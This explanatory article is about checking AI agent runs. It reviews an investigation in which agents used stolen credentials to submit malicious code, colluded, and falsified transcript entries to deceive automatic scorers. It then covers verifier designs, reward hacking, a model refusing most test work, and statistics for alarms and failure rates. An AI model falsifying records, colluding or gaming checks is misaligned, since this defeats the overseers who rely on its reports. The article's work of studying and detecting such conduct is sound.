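OpenAI had shut down the internal model and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not question it or rerun an agent under different conditions. They also had to request each dataset because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the scope at seven questions about June 26 to July 13, which left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had said that a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

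OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their findings.

### Whether the analysing model can be trusted

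Sol's accounts often adopted an agent's own view of its actions. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another copy of Sol review the case. Its review suggested that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the behaviour.

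This could be poor judgment, or something like the favour some judges show their own model family. The investigators also raise the worse possibility that Sol misled them deliberately. Copies of Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew to be out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made Sol more likely to join in. The investigators noticed no specific lies, but are not confident they would have detected one.

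The risk varies by finding. If Sol reports that an agent joined the attack, a person can check the cited entry. But the investigators also report that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, and this depends mostly on what Sol did not find. A model that overlooked or concealed such reasoning would have produced the same result. OpenAI's own monitoring for severe deception had also found nothing notable, which is some reassurance, but that work was unfinished.

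Critics of the investigation argued that the method might be acceptable now but would fail completely if the models were cooperating with one another. An analysing model that was protecting the agents could leave the worst entries off its list. Some critics asked why the investigators had not used another company's model. Others doubted that an investigation could be independent when OpenAI controlled access and redactions.

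The investigators largely accept the point about cooperation, but say they relied on Sol because they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the models they used, but he doubts that this will hold in future incidents. Their argument justifies using a model, but investigators still need to test its work.

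One test would be to repeat a sweep with a model from another developer and compare the lists. Suppose, after people have removed the false alarms, the first model has found a cases, the second has found b, and m cases are on both lists. If the models miss cases independently of each other, the total number of cases is about

N = ab / m

With invented figures of a = 100, b = 90 and m = 75, N is 120. The first model would have missed about 20 cases, and about 5 would be on neither list. If some cases are hard for every model to notice, or if the models cooperate, the true number missed would be higher.

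### When the transcript is false

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the about 1,300 transcripts they evaluated, or roughly 7%, so the record in those transcripts did not match what had happened. The figure is a share of transcripts, not of entries. It is also not a rate for agents in general, because OpenAI had chosen nearly all of these transcripts from tens of thousands of runs for their connection to the board or the attack.

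All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They think the true number of affected transcripts is somewhat higher, because the sweep missed several cases they found in other ways. They can't rule out subtler changes, but they argue that agents would probably have made some attempts of moderate difficulty before a perfect one, and they saw none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends partly on the same sweeps.

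The agents' reasoning shows that many of them expected a model to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in a forbidden way. This expectation gave them a reason to falsify the evidence a verifier would use, even though OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with a looser definition came to about 50%. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was always to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

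An early sweep for deception had missed the falsified entries. The investigators learned of them only on their third visit, after they had followed up that sweep's results and run another specifically for tampering.

A citation that correctly points to a false record is still false evidence. Suppose turn 20 of the refund agent's transcript falsely records a manager approving the 340-dollar payment. The verifier passes the run and cites turns 12, 20 and 27. All three turns exist, and the explanation describes them accurately. Together they justify a pass, and removing turn 20 would change the rating. The citations have all four properties of a good citation, even though no manager approved the refund.

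A more capable verifier may not help, because the falsified transcript of a failed run can be identical to the transcript of a successful one, just as two different runs can have the same summary. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* has a rule against relying on the agent's own narration, but this does not solve the problem either, because the rule works only if tool results are independent of the agent.

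The shop would need a record that the agent cannot change, such as the managers' own approval log, or a check of the shop's accounts after the run. The message board similarly gave the investigators a second record of the same events to compare with the transcripts. The board was not fully secure, since some agents tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw none succeed.

### When the record is sound but the test is not

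The UK AI Security Institute had a simpler problem when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models. It wanted to know whether the models' scores on cybersecurity tasks reflected what they could do. Each model had made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, which also involved finding a flag. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

The team first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then measured features of the transcripts such as length and tool use, and finally searched for particular statements using keywords and a language model. One model, which the institute calls B4, had refused to do much of the work. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of its messages were refusals. It usually typed the refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The benchmark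 counted these attempts as failures, but they don't show whether B4 could have solved the tasks.

Other models gave up more gradually. They declared a task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long farewell messages instead of using their tools. Two models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although the team had set it to "high". Problems like these can make a pass rate understate a model's ability, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that software bugs can too.

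The team found B4's refusals without relying on a judge, because a plot of transcript lengths showed something was wrong. The language model's results are less certain. It read one message at a time from a subset of the tasks, and the team treated its labels as accurate for the analysis but recommends validating them. It found almost no refusals by the newest model from B4's developer, while the keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of that model's transcripts. Both results can be right, because the search counted any transcript with at least one match, whereas the language model's figure was the share of messages labeled as refusals in each transcript.

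Reading transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. The following month, it described an incident in which an agent under test had proposed a malicious change to a real public software project. The institute reviewed all 122 runs using automatic scanning and expert analysis. It also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. Manual review can support that claim only for cheating that leaves signs in the transcript.

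## From a score to evidence that can be rerun

A verifier that reads only a transcript cannot correct the transcript's omissions or errors. It may do better if it also inspects what the agent left behind, such as a file, a database or a payment, and saves its checks so that someone else can repeat them. Researchers have tested one verifier of each kind on the same runs, so the two can be compared. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a run from its transcript. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has models run checks and return a certificate listing what they checked and found.

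The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use the command line for tasks such as recovering a database or speeding up a query. Hidden tests determine whether each run passes.

### A score between the whole numbers

An ordinary judge outputs a single score, usually the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues instead use the expected score, which is the average of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. The conceptual-reasoning judge does the same with its ten digits.

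Suppose the shop has two runs of the same 340-dollar refund case. In one, a manager approved the payment, and in the other nobody did. A judge scores both from 1 to 5, with these invented probabilities:

| | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approved | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.2 |
| No approval | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 3.5 |

The first run's expected score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. The two runs have different expected scores, but an ordinary judge would give both a 4 because that is the most likely score for each.

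The full method averages over C criteria and K repeated evaluations:

R = (1/CK) Σ Σ Σ p(v) φ(v)

The three sums run over the criteria, the repeats and the possible score tokens v. The model gives each token the probability p(v), and φ(v) is the number that the token represents.

The judge reads the runs in pairs. Software rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1 and turns the difference into a preference for run i over run j:

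P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

For the two refund runs, the rescaled scores are 0.8 and 0.625, so the preference for the approved run is 54%. This number is useful for ranking but is not a calibrated probability. Even if one run received the top score and the other the bottom, the formula would give only 73%.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many runs. Kwok and colleagues therefore start by arranging the runs in a random ring and comparing each with its two neighbours. Each run appears first in one prompt and second in the other, to cancel any preference for a position. They then compare all the runs with the few that did best. With 20 runs per task, 52.6% of the runs succeeded on average. This method picked a successful run 67.1% of the time, nearly as often as comparing every pair (67.4%), with about a quarter fewer comparisons.

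### Three ways to improve the score

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. Accuracy is how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the successful attempt the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% → 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% → 77.5% |
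| From any single criterion to three combined | 75.2–76.4% → 78.3% |

A finer scale preserves small differences that rounding would remove, though it gives the judge no new information about a run. Repeating the evaluation averages out random variation but does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, so the gains shrink as the number of repeats grows. The three criteria are whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Asking about them separately makes it less likely that one conspicuous feature determines the whole score.

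Two runs of the same task show what the expected score can and can't do. The task was to make a slow database query faster without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output directly with the new query's. The other agent stopped waiting, copied the database, added indexes to the copy and ran the original query there. It then deleted the files it had used for the comparison. Its new query failed the hidden test.

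In its written reasoning, the judge reliably identified the flawed comparison but often called it minor. In 100 evaluations on a scale of 1 to 5, the ordinary judge tied the two runs 88 times and ranked the successful one higher 12 times. Expected scores ranked the successful run higher 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale. Settling the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have ranked the successful run higher about 56 times, so the improvement is real. But the ordinary judge never ranked the failed run higher, while the expected score on the 20-point scale did so 23 times.

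A better ranking doesn't help the shop if it has only one refund run and needs to know whether that run failed. In some of the ties, both runs received 5 out of 5, so a judge that rated only the failed run might well have passed it.

The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which the developers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not release, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair and gave that analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced the scores. This approach was right 80.1% of the time with one evaluation, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. The stronger model's analysis seems to have helped, but the final number measures Gemini's uncertainty, not GPT-5.5's.

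### How a certificate is built

Sun and colleagues divide the work among six roles, each played by a separate call to a language model. An ordinary program passes information between them and computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass directly.

The first role, the extractor, reads the task, the transcript and the agent's answer, then rewrites the run as a graph of claims. Some claims refer to tool calls, and the program generates those claims from the record. Others are steps in the agent's argument, and the last claim is that the delivered result is correct. The extractor finishes before any check begins, so the results of the checks can't influence which claims it writes down.

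Next, the compiler turns each claim into checkable requirements. For the final claim, it receives only the task and information about the environment before the run, not the transcript, the agent's answer or the delivered files. This is meant to stop the agent from redefining success. If an agent reports that "the provided tests pass", a compiler given that report might adopt that as the requirement, even if the task asked for more.

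A critic then tries to describe a result that would meet all the requirements and still be wrong, or a correct result that would break one of them. The compiler repairs the requirements in response. If an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.

For each remaining requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it and a third reviews the evidence. A check can be a test program, a file inspection, a calculation or a formal proof. The third model assesses whether the check determines if the requirement is met and whether the second model ran it faithfully, and can have the check rerun. A crash or a malformed answer counts as a failed check and never as support.

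Finally, the program applies fixed rules:

| Verdict | Condition for the delivered result |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the delivered state |
| Supported | Every requirement holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Some checks could not run, and all the others found the requirement met |
| Unverified | A check failed to finish, or all the evidence comes from the record |
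| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a mandatory requirement |

A result that fails only an optional requirement can still be rated partial. When the system chooses among several runs, it picks the one with the best verdict.

### Evidence from the record and from the delivered state

The rule for "unverified" depends on where the evidence comes from. Record evidence comes from the recorded tool calls and results, while delivered-state evidence comes from inspecting the files, databases or programs that exist when the run ends. The compiler marks each requirement with the kind of evidence it needs. Record evidence can neither satisfy nor refute a requirement that needs delivered-state evidence.

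If an agent's transcript shows that it saved a report and that the save succeeded, this is good evidence that the save happened. It is weaker evidence that the report is still there, because a later command may have overwritten it. The transcript may also lack the section that matters, because the agent may have printed only part of the file. The Hugging Face investigation also found that agents sometimes falsify entries. The program therefore returns "unverified" if every requirement for the final result was checked only against the transcript, even if every check passed.

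The experiments on Terminal-Bench did not fully separate the two kinds of evidence. The published data contained only transcripts, so Sun and colleagues replayed each agent's commands in the official software environment and captured the resulting state. Replaying a command can expose a false tool result because it produces the real output, but this method can't recover a command missing from the transcript.

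### The refund as a certificate

Suppose the shop asks for a certificate for the 340-dollar refund and attaches its policy to the task. The compiler might write these requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence needed | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer received the refund once | Delivered state | Look up payments for the order | Holds |
| A manager approved any payment above 200 dollars before it went out | Delivered state | Compare the payment with the managers' approval log | Refuted |
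| The agent told the customer the outcome | Record | Read the closing message | Holds |

The verdict is "refuted". The certificate keeps both database queries and their results, so a manager can rerun the queries without reading any of the forty turns.

A false approval at turn 20 would not change the verdict, because the record can't satisfy the second requirement and the log still contains no approval. If the verifier couldn't access the log, the check would be unavailable and the verdict would be "partial".

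An empty log is conclusive if managers must log every approval, but only a sign of trouble if they sometimes approve refunds by phone and forget to log them. The rules do not allow a refutation on such a sign, so the verdict would be "unverified" and the staff would have to ask the manager.

This design could miss the failure in the running example. The agent retrieved the policy at turn 12, but the compiler has no access to the transcript, so it may not have the 200-dollar limit unless the shop attaches the policy. It might then require only that the customer receive the money owed, which the payment would satisfy. The extractor could still record the claim that the payment followed the policy, and a check could refute it, but errors in the agent's own argument don't affect the final verdict. That rule is sensible for a maths problem, where a flawed derivation can end in the right answer.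 For the refund, the missing approval is itself the failure, so the requirements for the result have to include approval.

### What six more tasks show

The comparison used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs for each, or 445 in total. The goal of each method was to pick a run that had passed the benchmark's tests. In 50 tasks all five runs had passed, and in three none had, so the choice of run mattered only in the other 36.

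| Method | Model | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Expected score, strongest published result | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Certificate | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Best possible choice | | 86 | 36 |

The experiment doesn't compare a certificate and an expected score from the same model, although Sun and colleagues argue that using GPT-5.6 Luna for both methods isolates the effect of the certificate. Luna does not expose its token probabilities, so the score in the first row came from the text of its answer, on a 20-point scale. This removed the main feature of the method by Kwok and colleagues. The second row includes that feature but uses a different model.

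The rule for ties may also have raised the certificate's score. A task counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first place had passed. If three runs all receive "verified" and one of them failed, the certificate still gets full credit, although a user who picked one of the three at random would choose the failed run a third of the time. A method that tied all five runs on every task would score 36 out of 36 without distinguishing between runs. Expected scores almost never tie, so they gain little from this rule. The paper does not report how many of the 30 successes involved ties.

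Even without these problems, 36 tasks is a small sample. If two methods are equally good, each task on which only one succeeds is equally likely to favour either. The certificate finished six tasks ahead of the written score. In the best case for the certificate, there were six such tasks and it won them all. Chance would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, about 3% of the time. If it won eight and lost two, the figure would be 11%. The certificate finished only about two tasks ahead of the strongest published score, and chance could easily explain that gap.

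The paper also argues that the scores were too close together to be reliable, since 77% of them fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Small gaps do not by themselves make a ranking wrong, however. If the scores are averages of the tournament preferences, as the setup suggests, much of the clustering comes from the formula, which keeps every preference between 27% and 73%.

The certificates took far longer to produce than the scores. An agent attempted a task in about three minutes, for about two cents. Scoring took about five comparisons per task, each lasting seconds, while certifying one attempt took tens of minutes. At 20 minutes each, certifying all 445 runs one after another would take about six days. A shop could hardly certify every refund this way, but it might certify large payments or disputed cases.

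A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the checks are useful. Sun and colleagues let an agent submit claims while it was still working and returned any the verifier refuted, along with the counterexample. With the verifier, the agent solved 11 of 12 public problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, compared with 8 without it, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63, and 45 of 50 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 37. Across the three sets, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. But the runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and the team did not give the agent working alone the same computing time to check its own work.

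### A faulty solution that passed the benchmark

One certificate refuted a run that the benchmark had rewarded. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. An eigenvector v of a matrix A is a direction that A only stretches, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching, so Av = λv. The program's answer had to satisfy this equation within a small tolerance.

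For matrices with two rows, the agent used a shortcut that subtracts the matrix's first entry from the eigenvalue. This works unless the two numbers are huge and nearly equal. The verifier tested 4,083 matrices and found one where the shortcut failed, with two entries of about −5.4 × 10²³ and two smaller than 1. The eigenvalue and the first entry differed by less than 1, but at that size neighbouring numbers in the computer's format are about 67 million apart, so the subtraction gave exactly zero. The second component of Av was 0.53, while that of λv was 0.

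The benchmark missed the fault because its correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size. Its speed test used 100 more of each size but never checked the answers. The certificate stores the matrix that caused the failure, so anyone can run the program on it and see the error, which a low score from a transcript would not have allowed.

Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task intended. The evidence for that is mixed. The agent delivered the program even though its late stress test had reported a failure on a matrix with two rows. But the fault appears only on extreme inputs, and an ordinary programmer could have made the same mistake. Whatever the agent's reason, the program broke the written requirement, and NumPy, the standard library the task used for comparison, passed when tested on the same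 matrix.

This case also affects how to read the 80 out of 89, because the benchmark's tests decided which runs counted as successful. The certificate could therefore lose credit for refuting a faulty program but never gain any.

### Checking deliverables in the agent's workspace

Gandalf, a verifier from the company Handshake AI, also inspects the delivered state but has a simpler structure, with no separate compiler, critic or reviewer. After the agent finishes, one model receives a copy of the agent's workspace and a list of criteria. It opens files, runs code and chooses what to check next, but it cannot change the agent's work. For each criterion it returns "met" or "unmet", with its reasoning and the evidence it used.

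*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BankerVerifierBench to test it, a dataset of 2,464 criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a valuation in a spreadsheet and presenting it in slides. Two practising bankers opened the files and judged each criterion separately. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest and corrected other labels where necessary.

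The team compared Gandalf with three other verifiers, all using Gemini 3 Flash. A second set, OpenClaw, is unpublished and has 396 criteria for personal tasks such as sending messages and making bookings.

| Verifier | What it examines | Errors, banking | Errors, personal tasks | Cost, banking | Cost, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and live tools | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 | $7.68 |
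| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | The full transcript | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, following a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 | $12.12 |

Gandalf made the fewest errors on both sets, but AutoRubric, which never opened a file, was only about two percentage points behind. The transcripts AutoRubric read include the arguments and outputs of every tool call, and therefore much of what the agent wrote into spreadsheets. On the banking tasks, AutoRubric was relatively good at checking single values and spotting missing sections. It was worse at judging a document's appearance, with an error rate of 17.0%, but Gandalf's was only slightly lower, at 16.1%. Neither was good at tracing a number from one file to another (15.4% errors for Gandalf and 14.1% for AutoRubric).

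Archipelago's results suggest that relying only on a snapshot of the files is risky. It did nearly as well as Gandalf on the banking documents, but its error rate doubled on the personal tasks, where success often depended on whether the agent had sent a message or changed a booking. The extracted text apparently left out much of the evidence of those actions.

Gandalf costs less than AutoRubric on the banking tasks mostly because it judges many criteria together, not because its evidence is better. These tasks have about a hundred criteria each, and AutoRubric sends the whole transcript again for every one. Gandalf judges about half of them in one session and reuses what it has already opened. On the personal tasks, which have far fewer criteria, AutoRubric cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf.

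Dücker and colleagues also tested which parts of the design helped. Removing the written guidance on banking conventions, the environment's special tools or both made no measurable difference to accuracy. However, with the guidance, Gandalf found more unmet criteria and raised more false alarms. The team never removed Gandalf's access to the files themselves, so the study does not measure how much that access contributes. Each task has only one run, and the same company built Gandalf, the dataset and the underlying banking benchmark.

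### Starting from a summary and inspecting the screen

When an agent operates a computer through its screen, a screenshot may not show whether a setting changed or a file was saved. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe VAGEN, a verifier that starts with a summary of the interaction and looks further only when necessary.

First, a model summarizes what appeared on the screen and what the agent did at each step of the run, leaving out the agent's plans and diagnoses, which may be wrong. The verifier reads this summary with the final screenshot and can give its verdict at once if the evidence is clear. Otherwise, it uses the summary to choose earlier screenshots to open. If these don't settle the question, it acts in the live environment by running commands or using the mouse and keyboard. Its verdict is pass or fail, with low, medium or high confidence.

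If an agent is asked to buy a book, the verifier could check the order page for the purchase. This is easier than searching the shop, choosing the book and paying for it. In the refund case, the verifier could similarly check the payment and the approval log, provided it knew that the refund needed approval.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier. VAGEN's verdicts matched human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a judge that read all the agent's actions and the last 15 screenshots, and 87.3% for ProRe, an earlier interactive verifier. The published figures imply that VAGEN passed about one in nine failed runs, while the judge passed about one in four and ProRe about one in five. VAGEN also rejected fewer successful runs than either, so greater strictness alone does not explain why it passed fewer failed ones.

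The team tested which parts of the system helped by removing or replacing them, and measured accuracy against the benchmark's scripts instead of human labels. The full system was 83.1% accurate. Accuracy fell to 78.5% when the system couldn't act in the environment, about the same as for the judge that read the actions and screenshots. Replacing the summary with the agent's own reasoning made almost no difference when the agent was Claude, but lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 82.8% with a weaker agent. This fits the team's explanation that weaker agents make more mistakes in their accounts, and that the summary leaves those mistakes out.

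A verifier that can use a live system can also damage it. It might test a refund button by pressing it and issue a second refund. For repeated checks, Cui and colleagues told the verifier not to change files or settings that mattered to the verdict. A shop would need to enforce such a limit through the verifier's permissions, as Gandalf does, because an instruction may not be enough.

### What the models still decide

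In all these systems, a model chooses what to check or how to interpret the result. Agent-as-a-Verifier limits this judgement more than the others do, but its fixed rules can only combine the findings they receive. The separation between its roles was also partly weaker in the experiments than in the design. Prompt instructions set most of the limits on which tools each role could use, although the models that handled evidence had no network access.

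In two of the verifier's six failures on the mixed tasks, the deciding checks couldn't run, in one case because the test environment couldn't run the required image model. In another two, the verifier rejected the only successful run because it read a clause too literally. For example, a video-processing task named three programming libraries that the agent could use, and the verifier rejected a run for also loading "sys", a basic component of the programming language.

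In the last two, it verified a failed run by trusting something the agent had produced. For a database recovery task, it checked the agent's results against the database the agent had repaired. This satisfied the rule about evidence because the database was part of the delivered state, but the check was not independent of the agent. If the refund agent had permission to write to the approval log, it could cause the same problem by adding a false approval before paying. A check of the log would then find the approval that the policy required. Distinguishing the record from the delivered state therefore does not guarantee a source that the agent can't change.

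A better model fixes some of these errors. Sun and colleagues repeated selected cases with GPT-5.6 Terra in place of Luna. One task was to find the document fifth most similar to a query. Luna had verified a wrong answer by comparing it with the agent's own recorded ranking. Terra returned "partial" and did not claim that the ranking was correct. But both models accepted the repaired database and rejected the video program for loading "sys".

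The saved evidence makes such mistakes easier to find, because a reader can see that the verifier compared the results with the agent's own database. It helps less when the compiler omits a requirement. If the refund certificate doesn't mention a manager's approval, every check in it can pass again when someone reruns them.

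## What ratings say about an agent in use

A certificate can settle one disputed refund, but a shop whose agent handles thousands of cases also has to decide which runs to stop early and estimate how often the agent fails. An imperfect verifier can help with both if the shop knows the true outcomes of some runs.

### An alarm for a run in progress

*E-valuator*, by Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, first appeared in December 2025 and describes a way to turn a verifier's scores into alarms. The verifier scores the run after each action, producing a sequence S₁, S₂ and so on. The method uses only these scores, so it works with any verifier but ignores explanations and citations.

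A rule that raises an alarm whenever a score falls below a cut-off is more likely to give a false alarm in a longer run, because each new score is another chance for one. If a good run had a 5% chance of a low score at each of forty turns, and the turns were independent, 87% of good runs would set off at least one false alarm.

Even if a verifier's probabilities are accurate, stopping runs with a low chance of success can stop many that would have succeeded. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. The first group contains about half of all successes, and stopping every run with a chance below 1% would prevent them.

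Sadhuka and colleagues use a sequential hypothesis test instead. The test starts from the assumption that the run will succeed, and after every action it weighs the evidence against that assumption:

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

Here p₀ is the probability of this sequence of scores among failed runs and p₁ is its probability among successful ones. If M is 10, the sequence is ten times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

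Suppose the shop's verifier rates each turn "fine" or "doubtful". It rates 10% of turns doubtful in successful runs and 30% in failed runs. If the turns are independent, each doubtful turn multiplies M by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each fine turn multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Three doubtful turns in a row raise M from 1 to 27, while a long series of fine turns moves it towards zero.

To find a threshold, consider the average of M over successful runs:

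Σ p₁ × (p₀ / p₁) = Σ p₀ = 1

The average also stays the same from one turn to the next, so in a successful run M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, and P is the chance of ever getting there, the average amount at the end is at least P/α. In a fair game that average can't exceed 1, so P is at most α. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the shop would therefore raise an alarm when M reaches 20, however many turns the run takes.

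### Setting the threshold from labelled runs

That argument requires the exact values of p₀ and p₁, which nobody has. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from labelled runs. At each step, they fit a simple statistical model that predicts success from the scores so far, and then apply Bayes' rule:

Mₜ = [P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)] × [P(success) / P(failure)]

The second factor removes the effect of how common failure is. The estimated ratio may be wrong, so a threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees anything. The team therefore uses a second group of labelled runs to set the threshold.

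For each successful run in this group, they record the highest value that M reached, its peak. They want a threshold that at most a share α of all successful runs would exceed. The correct value is the point c with a share α of peaks above it, but they have only n peaks from which to estimate it. The kth lowest peak falls below c only if at least k of the n peaks do, and each peak does so with a probability of at most 1 − α. The chance of setting the threshold too low is therefore at most

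P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k)

The team chooses the smallest k that brings this below a small number δ. With 100 successful runs and both α and δ at 5%, k is 99, so the threshold is the second-highest peak. The shop can then be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is at most 5%.

With too few successful runs, even the highest peak may be too low to use as the threshold. The method requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means at least 59 successful runs in this example. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm.

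### Fewer false alarms, but no limit on missed failures

The team tested the method on six sets of maths problems and general questions. They used three agents and two verifiers. One verifier was a prompted Claude Haiku 3.5, and the other was a trained model that scored each step. They calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, when the user allows a false alarm rate of up to 40%.

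| Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold from labelled runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the user's limit on all six datasets. Using labelled runs to set a threshold on the raw scores also stayed within the limit, but usually missed more failures. Few teams would accept a limit of 40%, and a stricter limit catches fewer failures. The verifiers were also weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70, so a better verifier should catch more failures within the same limit.

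On a set of maths problems, stopping the runs that were flagged early saved 16% of the tokens but lowered the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%. The other methods saved less than 2% of the tokens at a similar accuracy. The 16% saving does not justify the loss of accuracy unless stopped cases can go to a person.

The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a rule that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms. If the verifier's scores follow the same pattern in good and bad refund runs, M is no help in telling them apart, and the shop could keep false alarms within its limit while the agent repeatedly paid unapproved refunds. The method also scores actions only after the agent has taken them, so an alarm after turn 27 would come too late to stop the 340-dollar payment.

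Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user could swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. The shop would then need at least 59 labelled failures. If 5% of runs fail, its staff would have to read about 1,200 ordinary runs to find them. With a weak verifier, a threshold low enough to catch nearly all failures might also flag most of the good runs.

### Estimating the failure rate from flags

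For the overall failure rate, the shop can leave its alarms as they are and correct the total. Let f be the true failure rate, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. The share of runs flagged, q, comes from both kinds of run:

q = f d + (1 − f) a

Solving for f gives

f = (q − a) / (d − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, because reports often give the raw share of answers that a judge accepts.

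Suppose the verifier flags 60 of 1,000 runs, detects 50% of failures and raises false alarms on 2% of good runs. The estimated failure rate is (6 − 2) / (50 − 2) = 8.3%. At that rate, the verifier would flag about 42 of the 83 failed runs and 18 of the 917 good ones, which makes 60. The raw figure of 6% is too low because missed failures outnumber false alarms. If fewer than about 4% of runs failed, the same verifier would flag more runs than failed.

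The estimate also has a margin of error, which depends on the number of runs rated (n) and the numbers of failed and successful runs used to measure the verifier (m₀ and m₁). Its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + f² d(1 − d)/m₀ + (1 − f)² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (d − a)²

Lee and colleagues recommend a 95% interval based on a slightly adjusted version of this formula. If the shop measured its verifier on 100 failed and 100 successful runs, that interval runs from 0% to about 14%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, which is estimated from only two false alarms. The shop would do better to split its 200 labels into about 150 successful runs and 50 failed ones.

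Measuring the verifier on very few runs can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often film recommendations named titles outside a catalogue. One of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

The shop could estimate its failure rate more precisely without the verifier. If its staff read 200 ordinary runs and found that 8.3% had failed, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 12%, narrower than the corrected one. They also wouldn't need to find 100 failures first. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods using Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on measuring the result directly with the same number of human labels. On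 an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction is most useful when a verifier is very accurate, or when the shop can use one set of labels for many later batches of runs.

### No flags in 3,000 runs

Suppose the verifier rates 3,000 independent runs and flags none. Each run has at least a chance f × d of being a failure that the verifier catches, so the probability of seeing no flags is at most

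(1 − f d)³⁰⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this 5%, which is about 3 / (3,000 × d). Statisticians call this the rule of three. (E-valuator's minimum of 59 runs comes from the same calculation.)

| Detection rate | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 0% | None |

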